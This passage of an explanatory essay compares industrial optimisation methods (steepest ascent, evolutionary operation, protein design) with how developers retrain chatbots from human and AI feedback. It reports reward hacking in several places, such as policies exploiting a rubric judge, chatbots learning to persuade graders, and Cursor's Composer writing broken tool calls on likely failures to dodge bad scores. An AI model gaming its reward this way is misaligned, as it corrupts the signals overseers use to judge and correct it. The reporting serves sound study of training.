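Ma and Zhao recommend testing the selection process itself. The engineer draws a pool of candidates, measures the one the surrogate picks, and repeats with new pools. If none of the first 59 picks turns out to be badly overrated, the engineer can be 95% confident that the surrogate badly overrates its pick less than 5% of the time. With pools of 1,000, getting the same assurance from random candidates would take about 60,000 measurements without a serious error, because even one such error per 1,000 candidates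 could be enough to spoil most picks.

Ma and Zhao ran a similar test on 432 fitted surrogates. Results from 120 rounds of the test had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well each surrogate guided a search, while the correlation for R², the usual measure of accuracy, fell as low as 0.33. They used machine-learning design problems for which they knew every candidate's true score, so the exact figures may not carry over to a laboratory.

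The same reasoning applies to reward models. A developer learns more from having people judge the trained policy's answers than from checking the reward model on a random set of old comparisons. Ma and Zhao treat a test as valid only until the engineer retrains the surrogate or the candidates change. By that standard, a test of a reward model is valid only until the next policy update, because every update changes the candidates.

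### How many mutations to allow

Protein engineers often use a simpler safeguard, limiting how many mutations separate a design from the natural protein. An early success involved the protein that makes a jellyfish glow green. Engineers measured as few as 24 randomly mutated versions and fitted a simple model to features that a neural network had learned from over 20 million natural protein sequences. Their search rejected every sequence with more than 15 mutations. They built 12,800 designs across all the methods they compared, and about 10% of those from the best method glowed more brightly than the natural protein. In a smaller trial with a limit of 7 mutations, the success rate rose to 18%, and the designs were just as bright.

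The engineers chose these limits by judgement. For a second protein, an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, they used the limit of 7 because their training data contained only single mutations. That choice is sensible, but it doesn't show where the model stops being reliable.

Fahlberg and colleagues tested that directly with GB1. They used eight surrogates to design proteins with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations, making 41 for each combination of surrogate and mutation count, or nearly 2,000 designs in total. They produced the designs in yeast cells and measured whether each one reached the cell surface and whether it bound to antibodies.

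With 5 or 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the two simplest surrogates bound better than the natural protein. With more mutations, success fell sharply. In a retest, five of the designs that had still bound at 20 mutations all bound less well than the natural protein. Surrogates trained on at most two mutations were therefore useful at about 2.5 to 5 times that distance, but not at ten times. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (2021) had reported a similar pattern in a much smaller test. Of five GB1 designs with increasing numbers of mutations, only the one with 10 was soluble.

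The surrogate that ranked existing data best did not produce the best designs. A network that used the protein's structure was best at finding the top 100 of 121,174 four-mutation variants, but few of its 10-mutation designs bound better than the natural protein. Individual convolutional networks had similar trouble, but combining 100 of them solved most of it, whether Fahlberg and colleagues used the median prediction or a cautious one that 95 of the 100 networks exceeded. This supports using several reward models, provided they don't share the same errors.

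The success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) trained a model on 64 variants of green fluorescent protein and used it to design new ones with five or ten mutations. None was brighter than the natural protein, but many gave a stronger total signal, probably because they were more stable or the cells made more of them. The earlier experiment measured the glow of whole cells, so its 10% success rate may include such designs.

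### Measuring, re-fitting and designing again

A limit on mutations matters less if the engineer can measure the new designs and continue from the best. In *Optimizing enzyme thermostability by combining multiple mutations using protein language model* (2024), researchers searched more than 260,000 combinations of 18 mutations. They measured 25 designs in the first round, re-fitted the model on 99 measurements in total, and designed again. All 50 designs they screened were more heat-resistant than the natural enzyme. The best had 13 mutations, melted 10 °C higher than the natural enzyme, and was about as active. Thirteen mutations is more than most GB1 designs could tolerate, so a safe limit for one protein and property may be wrong for another.

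A second round can also reveal that the surrogate models the wrong objective. *Deep learning-guided dual-fitness evolution of T7 RNA polymerase for enhanced stability* (2026) describes a search for an enzyme that would work at 52 °C. After the first round, the researchers had no useful data on activity at that temperature, so they trained their model on the melting temperatures of 54 mutants. In the second round, they measured 40 designs that combined two to eight mutations. The median melting temperature was about 5 °C higher than that of the single mutants, and some designs showed activity at 52 °C.

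The eight-mutation designs gained the most stability but lost much of their activity, and the best design overall had four mutations. The researchers then used the second-round results to train a separate model of activity. More measurements of melting temperature alone would not have corrected the problem, just as more judgements of the same kind don't correct a consistent bias in people's choices.

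*Iterative computational and rational design generates diverse PET hydrolases for plastic depolymerization* (2026) reports the opposite trade-off. The researchers built up to four generations of plastic-digesting enzymes, using the best measured designs as parents and adding 7 to 9 mutations at a time. Some designs became more active, but keeping each step short did not prevent a large total loss in stability. Average melting temperatures fell by 8.8 °C among the descendants of one starting enzyme and 12.7 °C among those of another.

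Automation makes it practical to return to the laboratory often. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues) describes a system in which robots build and test the designs that machine-learning models propose. In four weekly rounds with fewer than 500 variants per enzyme, the system raised one enzyme's activity 16-fold and another's 26-fold, according to a summary from the US bioenergy research centre CABBI (2025). A 16-fold gain is an average of one doubling per round. The totals don't show how much a single round of 500 variants would have achieved.

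### A region that grows and shrinks

In these projects, people mostly chose how far each round could go. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) introduced TuRBO, an algorithm that automates this choice. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model that predicts the response and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. To propose a design, TuRBO draws a random surface consistent with the data and finds the surface's best point within a box around the best design so far.

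As in the preference-based algorithm described earlier, the box doubles in width after a run of successes, here three, and halves after a run of failures. A success is a new design that beats the best so far. *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists the other usual settings. If every factor runs from 0 to 1, the box starts 0.8 wide and can grow to 1.6. When its width shrinks below about 0.008, which takes seven more halvings than doublings, TuRBO starts again with a new box and model.

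Unlike the classical ratio test, this rule counts successes but ignores how much improvement the model predicted. On the NIST path, the first three stops were all successes, so TuRBO's rule would have doubled the region at the third stop, just as the yield levelled off. The ratio test left the region unchanged there, because the gain was much smaller than predicted. The count is simpler, however, and still works when the model greatly overestimates gains.

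A new factorial experiment resembles TuRBO's ordinary updates more than its restarts, which abandon the current hill. The experiment and the update both centre the search on the best point and refit the model, but TuRBO does this after every batch, while the engineer usually waits until the gains stop. TuRBO also keeps more data than NIST's engineer did. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) points out that TuRBO fits its model to everything measured since the last restart but passes nothing from one region to another. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) still describes combining local search with a consistent global model as an unsolved problem.

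Eriksson and colleagues also found evidence for fitting locally. In all 50 trials of a simulated robot task with 14 factors, models fitted to 200 points in a small region predicted new results there better than a single model fitted to 4,000 points from 20 such regions. The single model had to use the same noise and smoothness everywhere, so the result doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that a more flexible reward model benefits from keeping old judgements.

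### Laboratory measurements and human judgements

Fahlberg and colleagues tested their 50-mutation designs in yeast cells. If they had scored the designs with another network instead, as in the experiments with a gold reward, its scores might have been as arbitrary as those of the original 100. The yeast tests showed two kinds of failure. Distant designs from the simpler surrogates mostly failed to reach the cell surface, probably because they didn't fold properly. Many from the convolutional and structure-based networks did reach it, even with 50 mutations, but no longer bound to antibodies. Those surrogates had apparently learned more about folding than about binding.

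Laboratory measurements can still miss the real goal. The best GB1 designs gave a stronger binding signal than the natural protein, but their binding strength at equilibrium was not significantly different. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original measurements partly reflected how slowly the protein separates from its binding partner, and that the surrogates learned to favor slower separation. People can also misread a measurement. Ma and Zhao describe how an automated laboratory reported dozens of new materials, but independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

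Human judgement is also weak because the thing being judged can influence the judge. A chatbot can learn to write answers that persuade people they are correct. A protein can score well because of a flaw in a test, but it can't make the test easier to pass.

Failures also matter less in protein design than in a chatbot. A protein engineer can measure a hundred designs, keep the best and throw the rest away, so a success rate of 18% is excellent. A chatbot's users also see its average and worst answers, so experiments that report the best of 128 designs, or the share that beat the natural protein, make following a surrogate look safer than it would be for a chatbot.

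## Plant records and surveys of evolutionary operation

A factory that experiments on its own production line has to sell what it makes, whereas a protein engineer can throw away most designs. Yields in the first NIST experiment ranged from 24% to 52%, and a plant that ran like this for long would lose money. *Evolutionary Operation* (Box, 1957) describes a gentler method, in which the plant keeps producing while its ordinary staff make small planned changes to the settings, repeat them many times and average the results to reduce noise. Box thought a shortage of technical staff was holding back industrial improvement, so the method had to be simple enough for the people already running the plant.

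A full-scale plant's settings could usually be improved. According to the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Operation*, the settings it inherits from the laboratory and pilot plant are reasonable approximations at best. The method can improve on the current settings but is not guaranteed to find the best ones, so the chapter does not class it as a true optimisation procedure.

### A small square around the working settings

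With two factors, the staff run the plant at the current settings and at the four corners of a small square centred on them. These five runs make one cycle, which the staff then repeat. All the cycles using the same square make up a phase, which ends when someone decides to move the square or change the experiment.

The trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry illustrates this with a seemingly imaginary chemical, Polyglop 123. The first cycle, centred on 142 °C and 6 hours, gave yields of 89, 87, 89, 88 and 90%, with no clear pattern. After five cycles the averages favoured 143 °C and 6 hours 10 minutes, so the next phase started there. It took four phases to reach the current operating conditions.

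The staff write the running averages on an information board, with the estimated effect of each factor and its error limits, usually two standard errors either side. *Evolutionary Operations*, by Bender, Douglass and Kramer, describes a board displayed prominently in the plant, where anyone interested can follow the results. The first cycle repeats no settings, so the staff use a noise estimate from earlier work. From the second cycle on, they can estimate the noise from the differences between each new result and the earlier average at the same setting.

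A committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician decides what to do next, and Rutten lists its options. If a factor has a clear effect, the committee can move the centre of the square to the best corner, or try a few runs further along the favourable direction, as in steepest ascent. If no effect is clear, it can order more cycles, widen the square, replace a factor or stop. Box gave no fixed rules for this choice and relied on the committee's experience. Other researchers published formal rules more than thirty years later, but these determine only whether to raise or lower each factor, not by how much.

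Every cycle includes every setting, so slow changes in the process have little effect on comparisons between settings. If a new batch of raw material raises all five yields by three points, the differences between them stay the same. The NIST engineer, by contrast, visited each point on the path once, in order, so a steady upward drift in the process would have looked like progress.

### How many cycles a decision needs

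Suppose that single runs at the same settings have a standard deviation of σ. After n cycles, the average at each corner has a variance of σ²/n. The effect of a factor is the average of its two high corners minus the average of its two low corners:

effect = (ȳ₁ + ȳ₂)/2 − (ȳ₃ + ȳ₄)/2

Halving each corner's average divides its variance by four, and there are four corners, so the effect also has a variance of σ²/n and a standard error of σ/√n. An effect of half σ equals two standard errors after 16 cycles, or 80 runs including those at the centre. Even then, the estimate has only about a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors, because noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it. An 80% chance requires about 32 cycles.

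On a constant slope, halving the size of the changes halves the effect and quadruples the number of cycles. The table applies this to reaction time in the NIST process, using the slope and noise from the first experiment and assuming an average run lasts 200 minutes.

| Change either side of the centre | Effect on yield | Cycles to reach two standard errors | Total reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
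| 50 minutes | 22.3 points | 1 | 17 hours |
| 25 minutes | 11.1 points | 2 | 33 hours |
| 10 minutes | 4.5 points | 11 | 8 days |
| 5 minutes | 2.2 points | 43 | 30 days |

Suppose the committee tested 5-minute changes in reaction time, waited each time for the estimated effect to reach two standard errors, and then moved the centre by 5 minutes. It would take more than three years to get from 200 minutes to 350, the best setting the NIST engineer found. The engineer's fourteen runs took about two and a half days of reaction time.

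The committee does not have to wait for such strong evidence. If a factor has an effect of half σ, the estimate after one cycle has the right sign 69% of the time. Moving one step after every cycle, in whichever direction looks better, therefore gains 0.38 steps per cycle on average. Waiting 16 cycles before each step raises the accuracy to 98% but lowers the average gain to 0.06 steps per cycle. In the NIST example, moving after every cycle would cut the time needed from more than three years to about four months. Rutten notes that Box and Draper showed in 1968 that even a few cycles could bring a surprising amount of improvement.

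Changing the settings after every cycle works only if a wrong step does little harm and new measurements follow soon. The same is true of Brooks and Mickey's advice to spend few runs on each slope. The committee would also have to meet very often, and operators might not put up with such frequent changes.

Critics often call the method slow. The trade magazine Canadian Plastics warns that it takes far more trials than an ordinary experiment, all in real production time, and that a single phase can last several weeks. The usual reply is that the trials cost almost nothing, because the plant sells what it makes during them. Small changes to the settings also barely lower the average yield. If yield varies linearly with the settings, the gains at the high corners exactly cancel the losses at the low ones, so the average over a cycle equals the yield at the centre. Only curvature lowers the average,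 and that loss shrinks with the square of the size of the changes. With changes a tenth as large, the 1.9-point gap between the centre and the corners in NIST's first experiment would be about 0.02 points.

But a plant that takes three years to find a 30-point improvement in yield has gone without most of that improvement for three years. Evolutionary operation therefore suits a plant that already runs fairly well and can't risk bad product. A plant that can tolerate a few bad batches can find improvements much faster with an ordinary experiment.

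Another common criticism is that the method handles only two or three factors, and Bender and colleagues recommend one or two. The limit is more practical than mathematical. Each effect in a factorial design uses every corner run, so adding a third factor doesn't require more runs for the same precision. Sixteen cycles with two factors and eight with three both take 64 corner runs. However, each extra factor doubles the length of a cycle, which gives the process more time to drift before the cycle is complete. Fractional designs shorten the cycle, but plant staff working by hand in the 1950s would have found them harder to interpret.

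### Gains that plants reported

Most of the early industrial cases come from a 1966 review by Hunter and Kittrell. According to Rutten, the companies it covers used the method very profitably. Bacon (1967), writing from Du Pont of Canada in *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants*, said a variety of manufacturers had adopted the method because it was simple and inexpensive. Bacon reported mixed results from the few mineral processing plants that had tried it. Some results were very encouraging, but other plants struggled with large, uncontrollable variations in the ore they received. If such variations double σ within a cycle, the plant needs four times as many cycles for the same precision.

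Later records give more detail about individual plants. Rutten describes these four:

| Process | Factors | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymer latex (1971) | Addition time, temperature, stirring rate | Throughput up about 25% |
| Enzyme fermentation (2005) | pH, temperature, nutrient dose | Yield up 45% |
| Rock crushing (2011) | Starting speed, size of speed changes | Potential gain of 5% to 20% over a fixed speed |
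| Pet food | Two baking temperatures, later replaced | Moisture back at its target |

The aim in the latex plant was to improve the product's optical density. The gain in throughput came from discovering that shorter production times could still achieve the required density.

*Using Evolutionary Operation to Improve Yield in Biotechnological Processes* (Kvist and Thyregod, 2005) describes the fermentation case, at a large Danish company, and explains why a plant might choose this method. Conditions that work best in the laboratory often give lower yields at full scale, and fermentation varies a lot from batch to batch. Staff usually respond by changing one factor at a time. This keeps the product within its requirements, but Kvist and Thyregod call it very inefficient. With three factors, one-at-a-time trials need twice as many batches as a factorial design to estimate each effect with the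 same precision.

Testing every combination of high and low levels for three factors takes eight batches, and production conditions may not stay stable for that long. Kvist and Thyregod therefore split the trials into two blocks, so that conditions had to stay stable for only four or five batches in a row. Such a split usually has each factor at its high and low levels equally often within each block, so a shift in conditions between blocks does not bias the estimated effect of any factor.

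A gain of 45% is very large for a method that makes small changes. The company had probably been running the process far from its best settings, so other plants should not expect as much.

These cases are weak evidence of what a typical plant would gain. Companies have little reason to publish a trial that found nothing, and academic journals have little reason to print one. Rutten's table of applications after 1966 cites 32 works, of which 23 report laboratory development, three are research studies, and six are labeled industrial. One of those six may describe an invented example, and another contains no data from a real process, which leaves only the four plants above in almost fifty years. The table is not complete, since Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, discusses further applications in chemical manufacturing.

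The laboratory studies are poor evidence for the industrial method, although some report very large gains, including a 17-fold increase in one enzyme's production. A laboratory can start from bad settings and make large changes because its product won't be sold.

The information board may also have inflated some of the reported gains. A committee that looks at the board after each of ten cycles, and acts as soon as an effect passes two standard errors, has nearly a one in five chance of acting on a factor that does nothing. Moving such a factor doesn't harm the process, but the difference on the board is noise, and a plant that reports it as a gain overstates its improvement. Alternating between the old and new settings for a while after the final move would give a fairer figure.

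### Why most plants left it alone

Around the time of Lowe's paper, Hahn and Dershowitz surveyed industry about evolutionary operation. Rutten reports that the most common reason people gave for not using it was reluctance to disturb a manufacturing process that was already producing. Hahn and Dershowitz thought wider use would depend on active support from management.

This answer describes managers' attitudes and is not evidence that the method failed where plants tried it. It is surprising because Box designed the method to avoid disturbing production. Lowe's explanation, as Rutten summarises it, is that process supervisors would not accept any experiment that might produce substandard material or raise costs. They also refused to believe statistical tests when they were convinced from experience that there could be no real difference between the numbers on the board.

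These two objections reinforce each other. To satisfy the first, supervisors usually asked for the smallest changes they could measure. Small changes produce small effects, which take many cycles to detect, so the supervisor sees weeks of extra work followed by a difference that shows up only in statistical analysis. In the NIST example, a supervisor who insisted on changes of 5 minutes would be looking for a 2-point effect in yields that vary by 7 points from run to run.

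Little seems to have changed since. *Tools in Waiting* (Torbeck, 2012) reported that the method had yet to gain wide acceptance in drug manufacturing. Companies had often spent years getting a process to an accepted level of performance, and managers would not let operators experiment with the process even if that level was poor. Torbeck hoped that regulators' growing emphasis on continuous improvement would change this.

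Lowe also considered whether better versions of the method would help. Researchers had proposed several variants to fix its real or imagined faults, but Lowe knew of only one, the simplex method, that anyone had used to any extent. Two of the others came from Lowe's own 1964 paper. This suggests that statistical faults were not the main obstacle to the method's use.

Publication counts point the same way but are weak evidence. Rutten searched a database for works published between 2000 and 2014 and found 37,135 on response surface methodology and just over 100 on evolutionary operation, though some of the latter were about unrelated numerical methods. Researchers write about what interests them, and a plant can use a simple method for years without anyone publishing a report on it. Rutten suggests that some plants still use evolutionary operation and that others switched in the 1970s to models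 based on the physics and chemistry of the process. Published cases therefore probably exaggerate how well the method works and may understate how many plants use it.

### Letting a computer run the cycles

Sensors and computers remove much of the work that made evolutionary operation slow to run. In the rock-crushing plant, a computer ran the cycles. The plant used the method to keep adjusting the speed, since the best speed changes as the incoming rock varies and the machinery wears. The method could follow slow changes such as wear but not sudden changes in the rock, because it averages over many cycles and can't react to anything that comes and goes within a few of them.

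The pet-food plant also monitored its process automatically and looked for signs that it was adjusting the wrong factors. Its engineers compared the ordinary variance in moisture with a second estimate, half the average squared difference between successive measurements, which a slow drift barely affects. If the measurements rise steadily from 1 to 5, for example, the ordinary variance is 2.5 and the second estimate is 0.5. A large gap suggests that something outside the experiment is moving the process.

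A gap appeared after 18 hours. The automatic test detected the change, but the engineers had to work out how to respond. They replaced the two baking temperatures with the pellets' moisture on entering the oven and their flow rate through it, and moisture returned to its target. They traced the change to a rainstorm that had raised the humidity.

Rutten built a fully automatic version, which combines evolutionary operation with steepest ascent, and tried it on a robot that plays badminton. To save energy while still reaching the shuttlecock in time, Rutten combined energy use and arrival time into one score. The robot used 5% less energy than with its existing energy-saving controller. With stricter time limits, it matched the maximum precision of the existing system using 52% less energy. The robot was a research machine with no product to spoil, so these results do not address the managers'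 main worry.

Automation also removes the committee unless someone decides to keep it. Box (1991), in *Quality Improvement*, argued that the whole workforce has useful knowledge and creativity, and that every system produces information about how to improve it. An automatic rule based only on yield will accept a change that raises yield but makes the product harder to pack, while an operator on the committee might object.

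### What an AI developer could borrow

Nobody seems to have tested evolutionary operation as Box described it on a chatbot, so what follows is inference. A developer could simultaneously offer users the current version and four others that differ from it slightly in two training settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty and the number of training steps. Assigning questions to versions at random would serve the same purpose as repeating the cycle, because a change in what people ask would affect all five versions alike.

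Slowness would matter much less than in a factory. Suppose that people mark each answer as good or bad and that about half are good. Detecting a difference of one percentage point at two standard errors takes about 20,000 marks on each side of the comparison. A plant making five batches a day would need over twenty years to produce that many results, but a service that collected a million marks a day would need about an hour. Small changes become affordable when measurements are this plentiful. (Many developers already update products from live use in other ways.)

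The fixed reference would also be useful to a chatbot developer. In a plant, the centre runs show whether the whole process has shifted. Similarly, a developer who kept the current version running alongside its variants could tell an improvement in the chatbot from a change in its users. Including an older version too would help show whether several small improvements had added up.

Having people decide whether to move may be the most valuable part of the method, because collecting more marks does not correct a consistent bias in what people prefer. A committee that reads the answers can reject a version that scores better but gives worse advice. But it would have to resist choosing by score alone, which gets harder when results arrive every hour instead of every few weeks.

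Other parts of the method rely on features of a factory. According to Rutten, the conditions that suit it best include high-volume production, factors that staff can easily change, a process that settles quickly after each change, and a response that they can measure soon afterwards. A chatbot easily meets the volume condition. Its answers change as soon as the developer switches versions, but its users may take weeks to adjust to a new style. People can rate an answer within seconds, but it may take months to find out whether its medical or financial advice was sound.

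Small changes are safe in a plant because a change of one degree affects every batch only slightly, and staff can test a batch against its specification before selling it. A chatbot that has changed little on average can still give a few much worse answers, and users usually see an answer before anyone has checked it. Small differences in average ratings would not reveal these failures, so a developer would need to test separately for rare, serious ones before putting a variant into the cycle.

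Changes are also only partly reversible. A developer can restore an old version exactly, which an engineer cannot do with a worn crusher, but this does not undo the effects of bad advice that someone has already followed. Users also remember the variants they have tried, so someone who has grown used to longer answers may rate the old version lower than before.

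## Deployed AI systems and how often their developers return to people

In their detailed accounts of training early chat assistants, Anthropic and Meta both report collecting new human judgements about once a week. Each company found that its reward model became less reliable as the chatbot improved. That is a good reason to collect new judgements often, but it would justify an interval of three days or three weeks equally well.

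### Weekly rounds in 2022 and 2023

At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first collected 44,000 of these comparisons from a model without RLHF, then another 52,000 from a system that usually wrote sixteen replies and used a reward model to choose among them. In the last phase, which took about five weeks, they trained a new policy roughly every week and used these policies to collect 22,000 more comparisons, about 4,400 a week.

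They had noticed that their reward models were least reliable for high-scoring answers, and blamed a shortage of such answers in the data. The latest policy was a good source of them. In each round they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models, and trained a new policy instead of continuing with the previous one. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they kept several versions in use at once, which also let crowdworkers compare them directly.

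Between rounds, Bai and colleagues checked for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a policy against only one of the two models. The models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. An engineer could do the same by fitting two planes to different runs from one experiment. The test needs no new judgements, but Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any error both halves share.

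They also ran a controlled experiment with two policies. One learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies, and the other from the same number drawn equally from all three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so newer comparisons were more useful than the same number of old ones. But only a third of its data came from the weekly models, so the experiment can't show whether five weekly rounds were better than one large round of 22,000.

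Later rounds were also harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between the original model's replies but only 67% of choices between the weekly models' replies. As replies improve, the differences between them get smaller, and a developer may need more comparisons to find the next improvement.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each round of training, they had people compare the latest version's answers, to keep the reward model accurate on them.

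At first, the developers trained each version only on the best answers from the version before it. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem. Steepest ascent doesn't have this problem, because a factor that an engineer leaves alone stays where it is. In a neural network, training on one set of answers can damage an unrelated skill, so a developer has to keep testing skills that nobody meant to change.

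Meta's developers also used the new and previous versions together in the next round of annotation, so the people already supplying training data showed whether the new version was better, without extra annotation. This is very close to the earlier proposal to compare against a recent version.

### When contracts set the schedule

An industrial experimenter usually runs a new experiment when the gains stop, but a developer who buys human judgements may have to decide much earlier when to collect them. *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book (Lambert, 2026), describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks go largely to calibrating the instructions, and the developer hopes to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A small contract costs about $500,000.

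Developers have to book people with skills in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and can't always delay a project when they realise that later data would be more useful. If the model isn't ready, they may have to spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a version they don't trust. None of the stopping rules described earlier allows for these constraints. A developer who expects to need new judgements when progress stalls would have to book people before knowing when that will happen.

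The cost and difficulty also lead many new teams to skip human data altogether. Lambert says they use AI judges or existing reward models instead.

### Checkable rewards and AI judges in 2026

Automatic checkers suit mathematics and programming. For open-ended questions, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer method in which an AI judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a formula combines the scores into one reward. A rubric for medical advice might require the answer to mention a drug's main side effects and stay under 200 words.

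The second of those criteria doesn't need a judge, because a program can count words. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria in this way and trains a judge to reproduce the median mark that several leading AI models give each answer. People may have written the criteria, but at this stage human judgements reach the policy only through what those models had already learned.

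Automatic checks reduce developers' need to go back to people to judge whether answers are correct. A program that compares an answer with a known solution applies the same standard however much training has changed the policy. Learned reward models are less dependable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that many still perform poorly on unfamiliar subjects, levels of difficulty and formats, and they count long-term maintenance among the costs of using one.

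Some researchers check an AI judge with better AI judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a stronger panel that uses the same rubrics. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, similar to the agreement among human graders in other studies. Policies learned to exploit the training judge, including those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel can reveal this exploitation without new human judgements, but people have checked only the panel, and only on a sample of answers.

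An AI judge can also rate a model more favorably than people do. When GPT-4 compared Meta's latest Llama 2 chatbot with ChatGPT, it chose Meta's more than 60% of the time. Human judges chose Meta's 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, so Meta's won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

It is hard to say how often leading developers consult people now. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

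### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

The fullest recent record is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI characters that people talk to for entertainment on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes the developers' method in terms similar to Box's. They sample conversations around the current model, fit reward models to estimate the shape of the surface nearby, and choose a direction and a step size, aiming for steps large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting.

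Meta trained seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards, about one every five weeks up to April 2025. (One passage in the paper gives September 2025 as the end date.) Meta normally tested each update for a week by randomly assigning 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. It mainly measured breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which reflects how much.

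This gave Meta a control group and an easy way to revert. In those respects it resembles making small planned changes in an industrial plant, although each new version was a much bigger change than moving a temperature by one degree. Seven of the eight versions after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the increase came from changes other than following a reward model. The ninth version, for example, introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% in a user test.

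A reward model can also go out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on the newest batch of judgements included in its training and on the next batch. Some judges read finished conversations, while others chatted with the characters directly. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Latest data in the reward model (2024) | Finished conversations: newest batch | Finished conversations: following batch | Live chats: newest batch | Live chats: following batch |
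|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

The batches were 25 to 41 days apart. For finished conversations, the reward models' advantage over guessing shrank by about half to three-quarters on the following batch. For live chats, it almost disappeared in two of the three cases. Re-fitting on the new batch restored accuracy with little loss on older batches, which agrees with the simulated experiments in which keeping old judgements helped.

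A separate user test supports using recent data. Meta trained two versions from the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier models. The version trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The test did not vary how often Meta collected judgements or re-fitted the reward model.

### The version that went too far

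Meta's twelfth version barely changed breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%. A reward model trained on users' conversations had rated the new version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, rated the new version's answers higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised. They now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning, aim for a predicted win rate of about 60%, and try to stay below 65%.

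If the gain is the same on every prompt, a 60% win rate corresponds to a predicted gain of 0.41 in Bradley-Terry scores, and 65% corresponds to 0.62. The failed version had a predicted gain of 0.88. Meta's limit works like a trust region of fixed size, measured by predicted gain instead of distance. The next three versions stayed within it and increased engagement again. These results are encouraging, but one failure and three successes are too few to establish that 65% is the right limit. Meta had also changed its data and its instructions to annotators after the failed version used too many emojis.

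A limit that was adjusted with experience might work better, and Meta already had the data for one. Before launch, its reward models predicted that people would prefer each new version to the previous one 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, but human judges preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Even the largest human gain over 50% was about 70% of the smallest predicted gain, so the ratio test would not have enlarged the region for any of these versions. The comparison is rough, because people and reward models judged different conversations and disagreement among people pulls their results towards 50%.

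Re-fitting the reward model would not have solved every problem. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they had to clean up the prompts as well.

Engagement may also be the wrong response to maximise. Someone who chats with a character every night instead of sleeping would improve both breadth and depth. Meta also tracked problems such as unnecessary refusals and failures to follow a character's instructions, but a week-long test of engagement can't show whether people are glad a month later that they spent the time.

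### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, has a far shorter cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from people's use of the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of benchmarks. The process takes about five hours, so the company could release more than thirty versions a week.

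The short cycle keeps almost all the data close to the current policy. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make over-optimisation more likely. They also find the rewards noisy and need large batches to make progress. In user tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

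Cursor's method is close to evolutionary operation with a move after every cycle, which works only if wrong steps do little harm and new measurements follow soon. Cursor's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so measurements do follow soon, at least for immediate reactions. The benchmarks serve as a fixed reference, and Cursor doesn't release a version that fails them. But they are a weaker control than a group of users who keep the old version. In describing the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that existing benchmarks capture communication style poorly, although it matters to users.

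Frequent measurement did not prevent Composer from exploiting mistakes in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one for reading files. The model learned to write broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. A plant that left failed batches out of its yield figures would have the same problem.

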